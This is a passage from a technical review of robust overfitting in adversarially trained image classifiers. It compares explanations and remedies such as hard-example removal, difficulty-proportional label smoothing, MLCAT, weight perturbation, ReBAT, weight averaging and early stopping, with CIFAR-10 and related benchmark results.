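Removing images from the training set is a direct test of whether memorisation causes robust overfitting. The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a WideResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that adjusts its random starting points as it runs.

| Change to the training set | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
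|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest images removed | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest images removed | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| None, final checkpoint | 86.82 | 46.07 |
| 5,000 hardest images removed, final checkpoint | 85.99 | 48.81 |
| 5,000 hardest images given random labels, final checkpoint | 82.31 | 45.67 |

Training on a fifth less data normally reduces robustness, and removing the easiest images did lower it by 2.1 points. Removing the same number of hard images raised it by 1.6 points. The smaller training set can't explain that gain, so it must depend on which images were removed. Removing the hard images also lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points, which again suggests that they are useful when the network isn't under attack.

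The true labels of the 5,000 hardest images were hardly more useful for robustness than random ones. Replacing them with random labels lowered final robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing the images altogether raised it by 2.7 points.

However, removing the hardest images didn't eliminate robust overfitting here. The network trained without the 5,000 hardest images still ended at 48.81%, three points below the 51.80% in the first row, which seems to come from a best checkpoint. There is also no clear boundary between helpful and harmful images. Robust accuracy improved as Lee and colleagues removed up to about 20% of the training set, starting with the hardest images, and declined beyond that. The benefit was smaller at smaller budgets.

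### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Because the right cut-off is so hard to find, Lee and colleagues keep every image and soften the labels of the difficult ones. They call this difficulty-proportional label smoothing, or DPLS. The network trains normally for 90 epochs while the program records how often it misclassifies each unaltered image. The program rescales these scores so that the easiest image has sᵢ = 0 and the hardest has sᵢ = 1. From then on, the correct class of image i has the target probability

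$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i,$$

and the other classes share the remainder equally. On CIFAR-10 they set λ to 0.5. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, an image of middling difficulty gets 0.75 for the correct class, and the hardest gets 0.5, with about 0.056 for each of the nine other classes.

The next table compares DPLS, removal of the hardest 10% of images, and uniform label smoothing, each added to PGD training at 8/255. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images.

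| Robust accuracy under A³ (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.80 | 27.36 | 35.20 | 33.12 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 52.56 | 28.05 | 40.87 | 33.15 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 51.99 | 27.67 | 38.44 | 32.05 |
| DPLS | 54.03 | 29.33 | 42.01 | 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing and DPLS use nearly the same amount of smoothing on average (targets of 0.900 and 0.897 for the correct class), yet uniform smoothing gained 0.2 points and DPLS gained 2.2. Where the smoothing is applied evidently matters more than the amount. Standard accuracy was practically unchanged, at 87.13% compared with 87.19%. At budgets of 4/255 and 2/255, DPLS gained 2.1 and 1.5 points.

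On SVHN, DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, a gain of almost 24 points, but the gain under A³ was 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the difference looks like gradient masking, and treat the smaller figure as the real improvement.

In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, DPLS reached 53.98% robust accuracy under A³, compared with 52.84% for temporal ensembling. Combining DPLS with weight averaging gave 55.91%. The learning curves show that DPLS lowers robust accuracy on the training set, mainly because the network no longer fits the hardest images, but raises it on the test set, so the generalisation gap narrows from both sides. This is better than only fitting the training set less, and it is the pattern to look for in sparse networks, which researchers hope will memorise less because they have fewer weights.

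### The case against small-loss examples

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared CIFAR-10 training runs at budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust overfitting didn't occur at small budgets, where most training images ended with a small loss. It did occur at large budgets, where many images had small losses and many had large ones. Either the small-loss or the large-loss images might be responsible, so they removed each group in turn at a budget of 8/255.

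Yu and colleagues found that removing images with a large loss around epoch 100 left a considerable late drop in robust accuracy, while removing images with a small loss from the beginning eliminated it. Among the small-loss images, the drop came mainly from those whose loss became small after the learning-rate cut, rather than those whose loss was already small before it. They think that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on these images becomes too weak for it to learn from, and that continuing to train on them does harm.

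Their remedy is minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which checks each attacked image's loss against a threshold in every batch. Images with a loss above the threshold contribute to training as usual. For images below it, the algorithm raises the loss, either by rescaling it or by perturbing the weights, so that no image drops out of the training set. Yu and colleagues report that both versions eliminate robust overfitting and improve robustness. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) independently reports that the weight-perturbing version reduces the share of low-loss images. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 left more than 40% of the training images with a loss below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability above 61% for the correct class. With MLCAT, the share was about 20%.

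Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, extended the idea to ordinary training. They define over-memorisation as a sudden jump to high confidence on certain training images, which persists even if those images are removed from training. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 run, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20 percentage points after the first learning-rate cut. Removing all such images raised final standard accuracy from 95.16% to 95.37%. Removing only those that fell below 0.2 after the cut raised it to 95.58%, while removing only those already below 0.2 before the cut lowered it to 94.43%. The images that fell below 0.2 after the cut barely needed further training to stay fitted, since their loss rose by only 0.01 after removal.

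The effects on accuracy are small, and this experiment involved no attacks. In adversarial training, Lin and colleagues found that about 90% of the images the network was most confident about under attack were also among those it was most confident about when they were unaltered. They could therefore identify over-memorised images by the loss on the unaltered versions. Their method, distraction over-memorisation (DOM), either skips these images or applies random transformations to them until their loss is high again.

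The version that skips images shows that the result of a removal experiment can depend on the attack used to evaluate it. Under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10, skipping images raises final robust accuracy from 45.16% to 52.52% and shrinks the late drop from 7.2 points to 3.0. But under AutoAttack, final accuracy falls from 42.70% to 32.90% and the late drop grows from 5.3 points to 10.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that skipping images discards useful information. The threshold for high confidence was also low. It excluded every image with an unattacked loss below 1.5, which means every image to which the network gave more than about a 22% chance of belonging to its correct class.

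The version with transformed images avoids this problem, but its benefit is modest. When combined with RandAugment, a standard set of transformations, its final checkpoint had 46.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.27% for RandAugment alone, and the best checkpoints were nearly equal. Yu and colleagues' removal experiment excludes images by a similar rule, so its result would be more convincing if it were also checked under AutoAttack. This objection applies less to Lee and colleagues' gains from removing hard images because they measured them under A³.

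### Do the two accounts conflict?

Yu and colleagues contrast their finding with the view that large-loss images cause robust overfitting. Much of the contrast comes from measuring difficulty at different times. An image that the network learns late might have a loss of 2.5 at epoch 90 and 0.3 at epoch 180. Lee and colleagues would call it a hard example because the network got it wrong for most of the run. Yu and colleagues would call it a small-loss example because of its loss at the end, and would place it among those whose loss fell after the learning-rate cut, the group they found most harmful.

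The removal experiments also differ in how they exclude images. Lee and colleagues remove a fixed list of images. Yu and colleagues' rule for small losses leaves an image out of the update while its loss is below the threshold and includes it again if the loss rises back above it. This limits how low the loss can go, which prevents the network from fitting any image too closely. DPLS has a similar effect on hard images. If the target for the correct class is 0.5, a network that matches it exactly still has a loss of about 0.69 when measured against the usual one-hot label.

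The two studies still disagree on one point, because removing images with a large loss at epoch 100 didn't prevent the late drop in Yu and colleagues' experiment, even though those images should include most of Lee and colleagues' hard examples. The network could probably still overfit the many images of middling difficulty that remained. The two groups also judged success differently, Yu and colleagues by whether a drop still occurred and Lee and colleagues by how high robust accuracy was. On this reading, the hardest images contribute to robust overfitting but aren't its only source. Tracking the same images under both definitions in a single run would test this directly.

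Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to an attack that is too weak on the harmful images, while Dong and colleagues attribute it to labels that are too confident. The interventions can't separate these explanations well, because raising the loss and softening the label both stop the network from becoming certain.

### Why a robust teacher can fail

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of an already robust teacher on attacked images, instead of one-hot labels. Even a highly robust teacher often fails to prevent robust overfitting, which suggests that overconfident labels are not the only cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers a theory of why these teachers often fail.

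The paper starts by looking for images that no student can learn robustly. Its authors trained 60 models of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each model at its peak robust accuracy. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, all 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 under attack. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. These "robustly unlearnable" images are therefore not simply mislabelled or corrupted, because larger networks can learn many of them. (By the same logic, pruning might increase their number while leaving the network fewer weights with which to memorise them.)

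The theory uses a two-layer network and two robust features, one of which the student can't represent. The student first learns the feature it can represent, and the gradients from the learnable images fade. The unlearnable images keep producing gradients, but the student can fit them only by using random noise specific to each image. If the labels are highly confident, the student memorises this noise, and an attacker can then exploit the memorised noise directions on new images. According to the theorem, robust error on new learnable examples approaches zero if the training set contains no unlearnable images, but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, if it contains a few.

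When the teacher is confident about the unlearnable images, the student memorises them, just as it does with one-hot labels. A teacher that is undecided about them prevents this memorisation, or at least delays it beyond the point where it sets in with one-hot labels. The confident teacher is no worse as a classifier, and its confidence is justified because it can use a feature that the student lacks, but training on its confident labels still harms the student.

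The proof assumes that the student cannot detect one feature, and it covers only a very small number of unlearnable examples, which can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has thousands for a ResNet-18, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism more than it describes real training. To test the idea on photographs, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in CIFAR-10 training subsets with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, robust overfitting became worse with PGD training and with a confident teacher. With an undecided teacher, robust test accuracy remained stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student does not fit those images.

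The choice of teacher made a large difference across five distillation methods. The late drop averaged 7.23 points with a teacher that was almost completely certain about the unlearnable images (entropy 0.059) and 0.53 points with a much less certain one (entropy 1.882, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.303). Final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the first teacher and 50.59% with the second. Across a wider collection of public models, students' robustness tended to rise with the teacher's entropy on these images and fall with the teacher's own robustness.

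Replacing the training images is an intervention, so it supports the claim that unlearnable images make robust overfitting worse when the labels are confident. The evidence about teachers is weaker, because two public models with different entropy also differ in architecture and training. A cleaner experiment would soften a single confident teacher's outputs on only the unlearnable images.

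## Do the learning-rate drop and sharp minima cause it?

In Lee and colleagues' runs, networks began to fit their hardest training images right after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. The cut may therefore cause robust overfitting. A related explanation is that training after the cut may reach a "sharp minimum", where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly.

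### Changing the learning-rate schedule

Stepwise decay is abrupt, so Rice and colleagues checked whether a gentler schedule would prevent the decline. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with stepwise decay and with four smoother schedules:

- Multiple decay lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 to 0.01, over 500 epochs.
- Linear decay holds the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowers it evenly to 0.01 over the next 50, and keeps it there for the last 50.
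- Cosine decay follows a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs.
- The cyclic schedule raises the rate from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs, then lowers it to 0 by epoch 200.

The smoother schedules gave smoother learning curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and their best checkpoints were all less robust than the best one from stepwise decay. The cyclic schedule was a partial exception to the overfitting, because its best checkpoint came near the end of the run, but Rice and colleagues think overfitting still kept its robust accuracy from rising further. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and final checkpoints worse.

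They also varied the stepwise schedule. The standard version, which cuts the learning rate to 0.01, reached 53.3% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. Cutting the rate to 0.006 raised this to 54.0%, while cutting it only to 0.03 or 0.05 lowered it to 52.2% and 50.7%, respectively. Moving the cut to different points between epochs 60 and 90 lowered it by at most 0.7 points. Robust overfitting occurred in all these versions. A low learning rate therefore seems necessary for the highest peak accuracy, even though the decline also begins at a low rate.

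Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, added the missing control, a run without a learning-rate cut. Its robust test accuracy didn't decline, even by the end of training. When they cut the rate at different epochs, robust accuracy began to decline right after the cut each time. They also varied the size of the cut at epoch 100, dividing the rate by factors of up to 20, and larger cuts led to more severe robust overfitting.

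Wang and colleagues chose when to cut the learning rate, so their result is good evidence that the cut triggers the decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But in Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, which started at a rate of 0.01, robust accuracy fell before any cut, so the decline doesn't require one. The low rate itself seems to matter more than the sudden change.

### The minimax-game account

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by treating adversarial training as a game between the attacker, PGD, and the trainer, SGD. At a high learning rate the two reach a balance, and robust accuracy on the training set stays roughly constant. Lowering the rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments to the decision boundary around individual images but doesn't strengthen the attacker.

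The trainer uses this advantage to fit non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label of an unaltered image but that an attack within the budget can reverse. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) measures the strength of a pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over unaltered images, and non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative by changing every image within the budget.

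Fitting such features could harm robustness on new images as follows:

1. Before the cut, the attacker adds faint cat-like features to a training photograph of a dog, and the network classifies the photograph as a cat.
2. After the cut, the network fits this attacked photograph and classifies it as a dog. In doing so, it wrongly learns to associate those cat-like features with the label "dog".
3. The attacker can now make the network mistake a test photograph of a cat for a dog by adding more cat-like features. Before the cut, it would have needed features of another class, which are harder to produce from a photograph of a cat.

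To test the memorisation step, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on the same altered images. Without a learning-rate cut, checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards classified less than 25% of them correctly, whereas with a cut the network classified most of them correctly.

In another experiment, they added non-robust features to the training images before adversarial training. When they cut the learning rate, stronger features caused a larger loss of robust test accuracy. The loss was much smaller when they didn't cut the rate. This supports the claim that the low learning rate and the non-robust features together reduce robust test accuracy.

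The explanation also predicts that if the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in the training set before the learning-rate cut, it should more often mistake attacked cats for dogs in the test set afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in a run without one. Attacked test images also contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network mistook them for, as the third step of the explanation implies.

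They then examined the confusion matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class i images that the network assigns to class j. If errors become more mutual, A should move closer to its transpose Aᵀ, which swaps rows and columns, and it did after the learning-rate cut. This is weaker evidence than the correlation between training and test errors, because the network might confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, in both directions for other reasons.

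Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Wang and colleagues varied the training budget from 0 to 20/255 and found that robust overfitting was most severe at about 10/255 and milder at larger budgets. Yu and colleagues' comparison stopped at 10/255, so it couldn't have shown this decline. On the minimax-game account, a very strong attacker can keep up with the trainer even at a low learning rate. A simpler possibility is that a network trained against such an attack never fits the training images well enough to overfit much.

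### Rebalancing the game

ReBAT, the method with almost no late drop in the earlier comparison, is Wang and colleagues' attempt to restore the balance. Alongside the network being trained, with weights θ, it keeps a second set of weights φ that is a moving average of the first:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \tau\varphi + (1-\tau)\theta,$$

where τ is between 0 and 1, and a larger τ gives more influence to older weights. The training loss on an attacked image x is

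$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big).$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to penalise the network when its predictions differ from the averaged network's. ReBAT also cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor than usual. In a separate test with the ordinary loss, Wang and colleagues divided the rate by 2 instead of 10, and the averaged network reached a higher peak and then declined only slightly. Rice and colleagues had found that a gentler cut lowers the peak, but they tested single networks. Averaging probably removes some of the random variation that a higher learning rate leaves in the weights.

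A variant called ReBAT++ also strengthens the training attack after the learning-rate cut. Raising the attack budget to 12/255, while still testing at 8/255, brought the averaged network's accuracy above 57% under twenty-step PGD, but a budget of 16/255 reduced robustness. Strengthening the attack also lowers standard accuracy, from 81.86% with ReBAT to 78.71% with ReBAT++ for the best PreActResNet-18 checkpoints.

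ReBAT can even benefit from longer training. Combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.22% after 200 epochs and 51.32% after 500. Ordinary weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.11 points from the same extension. The correlation between training and test errors also largely disappeared with ReBAT, as the minimax-game account predicts. But ReBAT's penalty also discourages sudden changes in confidence, much as Dong and colleagues' temporal ensembling does, so its success doesn't show that non-robust features are the cause.

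### What makes a minimum sharp?

The weights of a network with n weights are a point in n-dimensional space, and the training loss gives every point a height. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. For adversarial training, the relevant height is ρ(w), the average loss on attacked training images of a network with weights w. Its sharpness can be written as

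$$S_\gamma(w)=\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\rho(w+v)-\rho(w).$$

Here v is a change to the weights, and v_l and w_l are the parts of v and w that belong to layer l. If γ is 0.01, no layer's weights can change by more than 1% of their length. Suppose two networks both have a robust training loss of 0.5, and the worst permitted change raises it to 0.6 in one and to 1.5 in the other. Their sharpness values are 0.1 and 1.0, respectively.

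The limit is relative because the absolute size of the weights can be arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. An absolute limit would give the original and rescaled networks different sharpness values.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted the loss as they moved the weights in random directions, running PGD again for each set of altered weights. Earlier studies, which had found no link between sharpness and robust generalisation, had reused attacks made for the original weights, and these attacks are weaker against the altered network.

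Measured with fresh attacks, the loss around the weights of a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was flat until epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, and became steadily sharper afterwards. Over the same later epochs, the robust generalisation gap widened to 41 points. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend with other architectures, datasets and learning-rate schedules, and under the ℓ2 norm. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured both the average and the worst effect of changing the weights, and also found that flatness decreases during robust overfitting. Training methods that produced more robust networks also tended to produce flatter minima, including methods designed for other purposes, such as training with extra unlabelled images.

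However, a flat minimum does not guarantee robustness. A network with all its weights at zero has zero sharpness under this definition, because the perturbations scale with the weights, but its predictions are no better than chance. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy. It did not give the highest robust test accuracy, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training set. They concluded that flatness reduces the gap, but improves robust test accuracy only if the network also fits the training images well.

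### A variance term in a generalisation bound

Sharpness alone doesn't explain why robust accuracy jumps after the learning-rate cut before it falls. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, offer an explanation for both changes. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound, an upper limit on the average loss on new data that holds with high probability. Instead of a single set of weights, it applies to a distribution Q of weights:

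$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(w)]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat L(w)]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+C.$$

L is the robust loss on new images, and L̂ is the robust loss on the training set. P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, β is a positive constant, and C doesn't depend on Q. The bound is low if weights drawn from Q fit the training set and Q isn't too different from P.

Q represents the randomness of training. SGD estimates each gradient from a small batch of images, so the weights keep fluctuating instead of settling at one point. Where the loss curves upwards, these fluctuations raise its average value. In one dimension, if the loss is ½hw² and w fluctuates around zero with variance σ², the average loss is ½hσ². The same calculation for all the weights gives the term that Xu and Zhang call the curvature-weighted variance:

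$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\sigma_i^2.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and Σ describes how the weights vary together. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The sum on the right assumes that H and Σ have the same principal directions. Along direction i, the curvature is hᵢ and the variance of the weights is σᵢ². A sharp direction therefore contributes little to the sum if the weights hardly vary along it.

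If training at a fixed rate has settled into a steady state, Xu and Zhang derive

$$h_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,c_i}{(1-\kappa)\left(2-\dfrac{\eta h_i}{1+\kappa}\right)},$$

where η is the learning rate and cᵢ is the variance of the gradient noise in direction i. The momentum κ sets how much of the previous update carries over into the next, and was 0.9 in their experiments.

Right after the learning rate η is cut tenfold, the curvature and the noise are almost unchanged, but the weights begin to fluctuate less. The variance term soon falls roughly tenfold, and Xu and Zhang link this fall to the jump in robust test accuracy. The KL part of the bound grows as the fluctuations shrink, but only with the logarithm of the variance, so they argue that it can't offset the fall in the variance term.

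The lower learning rate also allows the curvature to grow. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature is too high, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In this model, training is stable only if hᵢ is below 2(1 + κ)/η. With κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001.

Xu and Zhang estimated the curvature at every epoch for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. The variance term rose again as robust test accuracy declined. In ordinary training, the curvature also grew while the learning rate was 0.01, but it fell almost to zero when the rate dropped to 0.001, whereas in adversarial training it kept growing. Their theoretical explanation for the difference is that a network can't reach a very low loss on attacked images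 without high curvature in some directions.

According to the formula, the noise may matter as much as the curvature. Doubling the noise cᵢ doubles the term, while raising the curvature hᵢ has a large effect only near the stability limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, raising the curvature from 10 to 40 increases the term by about 9%, while raising it from 50 to 200 increases the term by about 83%.

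The timing fits well, but the link to test accuracy is indirect. Xu and Zhang calculated the variance of the weights from their model, for at most 20 directions in a network with millions of weights. More importantly, the variance term is part of the average *training* loss in the bound. That loss keeps falling during robust overfitting, so the bound doesn't necessarily rise when the variance term does. Even a rising bound would allow a higher test loss without proving that one occurs.

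### Training with perturbed weights

Interventions on the weights can test the role of sharpness more directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, adds the sharpness to the training loss. The sum ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)] simplifies to ρ(w + v), so the aim becomes

$$\min_w\max_v\rho(w+v).$$

For each batch, the algorithm first attacks the images with PGD. It then takes one step in the direction that raises the loss L of the whole batch fastest:

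$$v=\Pi_\gamma\left(s\,\frac{\nabla_v L(w+v)}{\|\nabla_v L(w+v)\|}\,\|w\|\right),$$

with the gradient on the right computed at v = 0. Here s is a step size, and Π_γ shortens the change in any layer where it exceeds the limit γ‖w_l‖. Finally, the algorithm computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, updates them and removes the perturbation:

$$w\leftarrow(w+v)-\eta\nabla L(w+v)-v.$$

The two v's outside the gradient cancel, so the update moves the original weights using the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. PGD finds a separate change for each image, while v is a single change to the weights that has to raise the loss on the whole batch. Wu and colleagues found that one step was enough to compute v, so it adds little computation.

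In Wang and colleagues' tests with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP reduced the late drop in robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.20 points to 0.24. It also raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 47.51% with plain adversarial training to 50.09%. The results for a WideResNet were similar.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations improve the best checkpoint somewhat and large ones make it worse, probably because the network uses too much of its capacity to resist changes to its weights. The paper attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang found that AWP limited the growth of curvature but left the training loss high, and they suggest that AWP penalises some useful directions too strongly.

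### Averaging weights and learning from teachers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined two remedies, one for the weights and one for the labels. Some of them later wrote *Sparsity Winning Twice*. For the weights they used stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which keeps an average of the networks that training passes through. If w̄ is the average of n earlier sets of weights and w is the newest set, the update is

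$$\bar w\leftarrow\frac{n\bar w+w}{n+1}.$$

For the labels they used self-distillation, in which the student's teachers are networks of its own kind. Their public code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), loads two such teachers. With two teachers, a distillation loss has the general form

$$(1-a_1-a_2)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p,y)+a_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\|\,p)+a_2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_2\,\|\,p),$$

where p stands for the student's probabilities, q₁ and q₂ for the teachers', and a₁ and a₂ for the influence of each teacher. SGD updates the student's weights with the gradient of this loss, and SWA then averages them. Chen and colleagues also tested the resulting networks with attacks made for other networks, and report no sign of gradient masking.

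In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the combination reduced the late drop to 0.45 points, but a moving average of the weights didn't help without teachers, leaving a drop of 6.06 points. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, discussed below, reports a drop of only 0.32 points with SWA. The type of average may explain the difference. A moving average gives older weights less and less influence, so by the end it consists mainly of overfitted networks. SWA, which started after the first learning-rate cut in that paper, gives the networks from near the peak as much influence as the latest ones. On SVHN, however, SWA reached only 40.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.72% for early stopping.

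Self-distillation doesn't isolate the effect of flatness either, because it replaces one-hot labels with softer ones. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) justify a similar method with the same argument about overconfident labels as Dong and colleagues. They also observe that robust networks tend to make smoother, better calibrated predictions.

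### Reweighting the training trajectory

*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) proposes weighted optimisation trajectories (WOT), which decides how much of each recent change to the weights to keep. Starting from weights w, the algorithm trains for a while and records k successive changes Δw¹, …, Δwᵏ. Ordinary training would add them all in full. WOT instead sets

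$$\tilde w=w+\alpha_1\Delta w^1+\dots+\alpha_k\Delta w^k,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1.$$

It chooses the α's to lower the robust loss on held-out images, which on CIFAR-10 means 1,000 images removed from the training set. The α's start at zero, and each update is

$$m_i\leftarrow\mu m_i+\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{held\text{-}out}}}{\partial\alpha_i},\qquad\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i-r\,m_i,$$

where r is a learning rate, m_i carries over part of the previous update and μ sets how much. By default, WOT records four changes at intervals of 400 batches, which together cover a little over four epochs on CIFAR-10, and begins after epoch 100. The version called WOT-W uses one α for each change to the whole network. WOT-B divides the network into blocks of layers and gives each block its own α.

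Both versions prevented a late drop under AutoAttack, and WOT-B usually gave higher accuracy. The loss was also flatter around the weights WOT found. However, the held-out images seem essential. When the researchers chose the α's using training images instead, WOT-B ended at 41.02% under AutoAttack, below the 42.48% of plain adversarial training. Training the weights directly on the held-out images gave only 45.26%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit.

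The average α also fell close to zero after about epoch 150 for PreActResNet-18 and epoch 100 for the WideResNet, so the weights hardly changed from then on. WOT therefore works partly like early stopping, using held-out images to detect when further updates have become harmful. Nearly halting the updates would keep the network near a flatter region even if flatness did not contribute to its robustness.

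### Does flatness itself improve robustness?

The table compares the interventions under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first six rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last four from *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*. Each entry gives the percentage robust accuracy at the best and final checkpoints, with the drop between them in brackets.

| Method | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
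|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51 → 42.31 (5.20) | 51.94 → 45.87 (6.07) |
| Moving average of weights | 49.89 → 43.83 (6.06) | 52.65 → 46.34 (6.31) |
| Self-distillation with SWA | 49.82 → 49.37 (0.45) | 53.59 → 53.55 (0.04) |
| AWP | 50.09 → 49.85 (0.24) | 53.32 → 53.38 (−0.06) |
| ReBAT | 51.13 → 51.22 (−0.09) | 54.78 → 54.80 (−0.02) |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49 → 51.39 (0.10) | 54.80 → 54.91 (−0.11) |
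| PGD training | 48.02 → 42.48 (5.54) | 51.77 → 46.78 (4.99) |
| SWA | 48.93 → 48.61 (0.32) | 53.38 → 52.25 (1.13) |
| WOT-W | 48.04 → 48.36 (−0.32) | 52.84 → 52.88 (−0.04) |
| WOT-B | 48.90 → 48.96 (−0.06) | 52.23 → 53.89 (−1.66) |

Most of these methods nearly eliminate the late drop, and several also reach a higher peak. The results are broadly similar on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues measured a drop of 5.04 points for plain PGD training, 0.15 for AWP and 0.31 for ReBAT. On Tiny-ImageNet, the drops were 3.10, 0.05 and 0.75 points respectively, although ReBAT's final checkpoint was more robust than AWP's best.

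AWP provides the strongest evidence that sharpness matters, because it acts only through the weights and doesn't change the labels or the attack budget. But it also makes the training images harder to fit, so the improvement could come from less memorisation, and flatness could be a by-product. The other methods have the same problem. Self-distillation softens the labels, WOT almost stops training, and ReBAT limits how far the network's predictions can move from their recent average. None of the experiments changes flatness while keeping the fit to the training set constant.

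MLCAT, Yu and colleagues' method for images with a small loss, also suggests that memorisation and sharpness are hard to separate. Its weight-perturbing version reached a best accuracy of 50.70% under AutoAttack on PreActResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, slightly above AWP's 50.09%. On the WideResNet, it scored 64.73% under twenty-step PGD but 54.65% under AutoAttack. The ten-point gap, compared with less than six for AWP, suggests that part of its apparent gain under PGD came from gradient masking.

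Flatness therefore predicts the gap between training and test accuracy better than it predicts test accuracy. If pruning leads to flatter minima, as some researchers claim, it may narrow that gap without making the network more robust on new images.

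## Do early stopping, regularisation or more data prevent it?

Early stopping keeps a model from before robust accuracy starts to fall. Unlike weight perturbation, weight averaging and ReBAT, it doesn't change how the network learns. Rice and colleagues tested the usual treatments for overfitting, which penalise large weights or alter the training images, and found that none of them, used alone, did better than early stopping. Adding several hundred thousand new images does more, because it stops robust accuracy from declining late in training.

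### Early stopping on held-out images

Early stopping requires measuring robustness on images outside the training set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest, and tracked its accuracy under PGD on the held-out images. The checkpoint that did best on those images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

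A thousand images can be enough to choose a checkpoint, because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. An unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together and hardly affects which one scores highest. The measured accuracy of any single checkpoint is less reliable. If a network's true accuracy is 53%, the measured figure has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

Early stopping takes little extra compute, but it doesn't remove the cause of the decline, and the network would still overfit if training continued. The peak also comes shortly after the learning-rate cut, so stopping there gives up whatever the network could still have learned at the low rate. Methods that keep later training useful can do better. ReBAT, for example, ended with higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training had at its best checkpoint.

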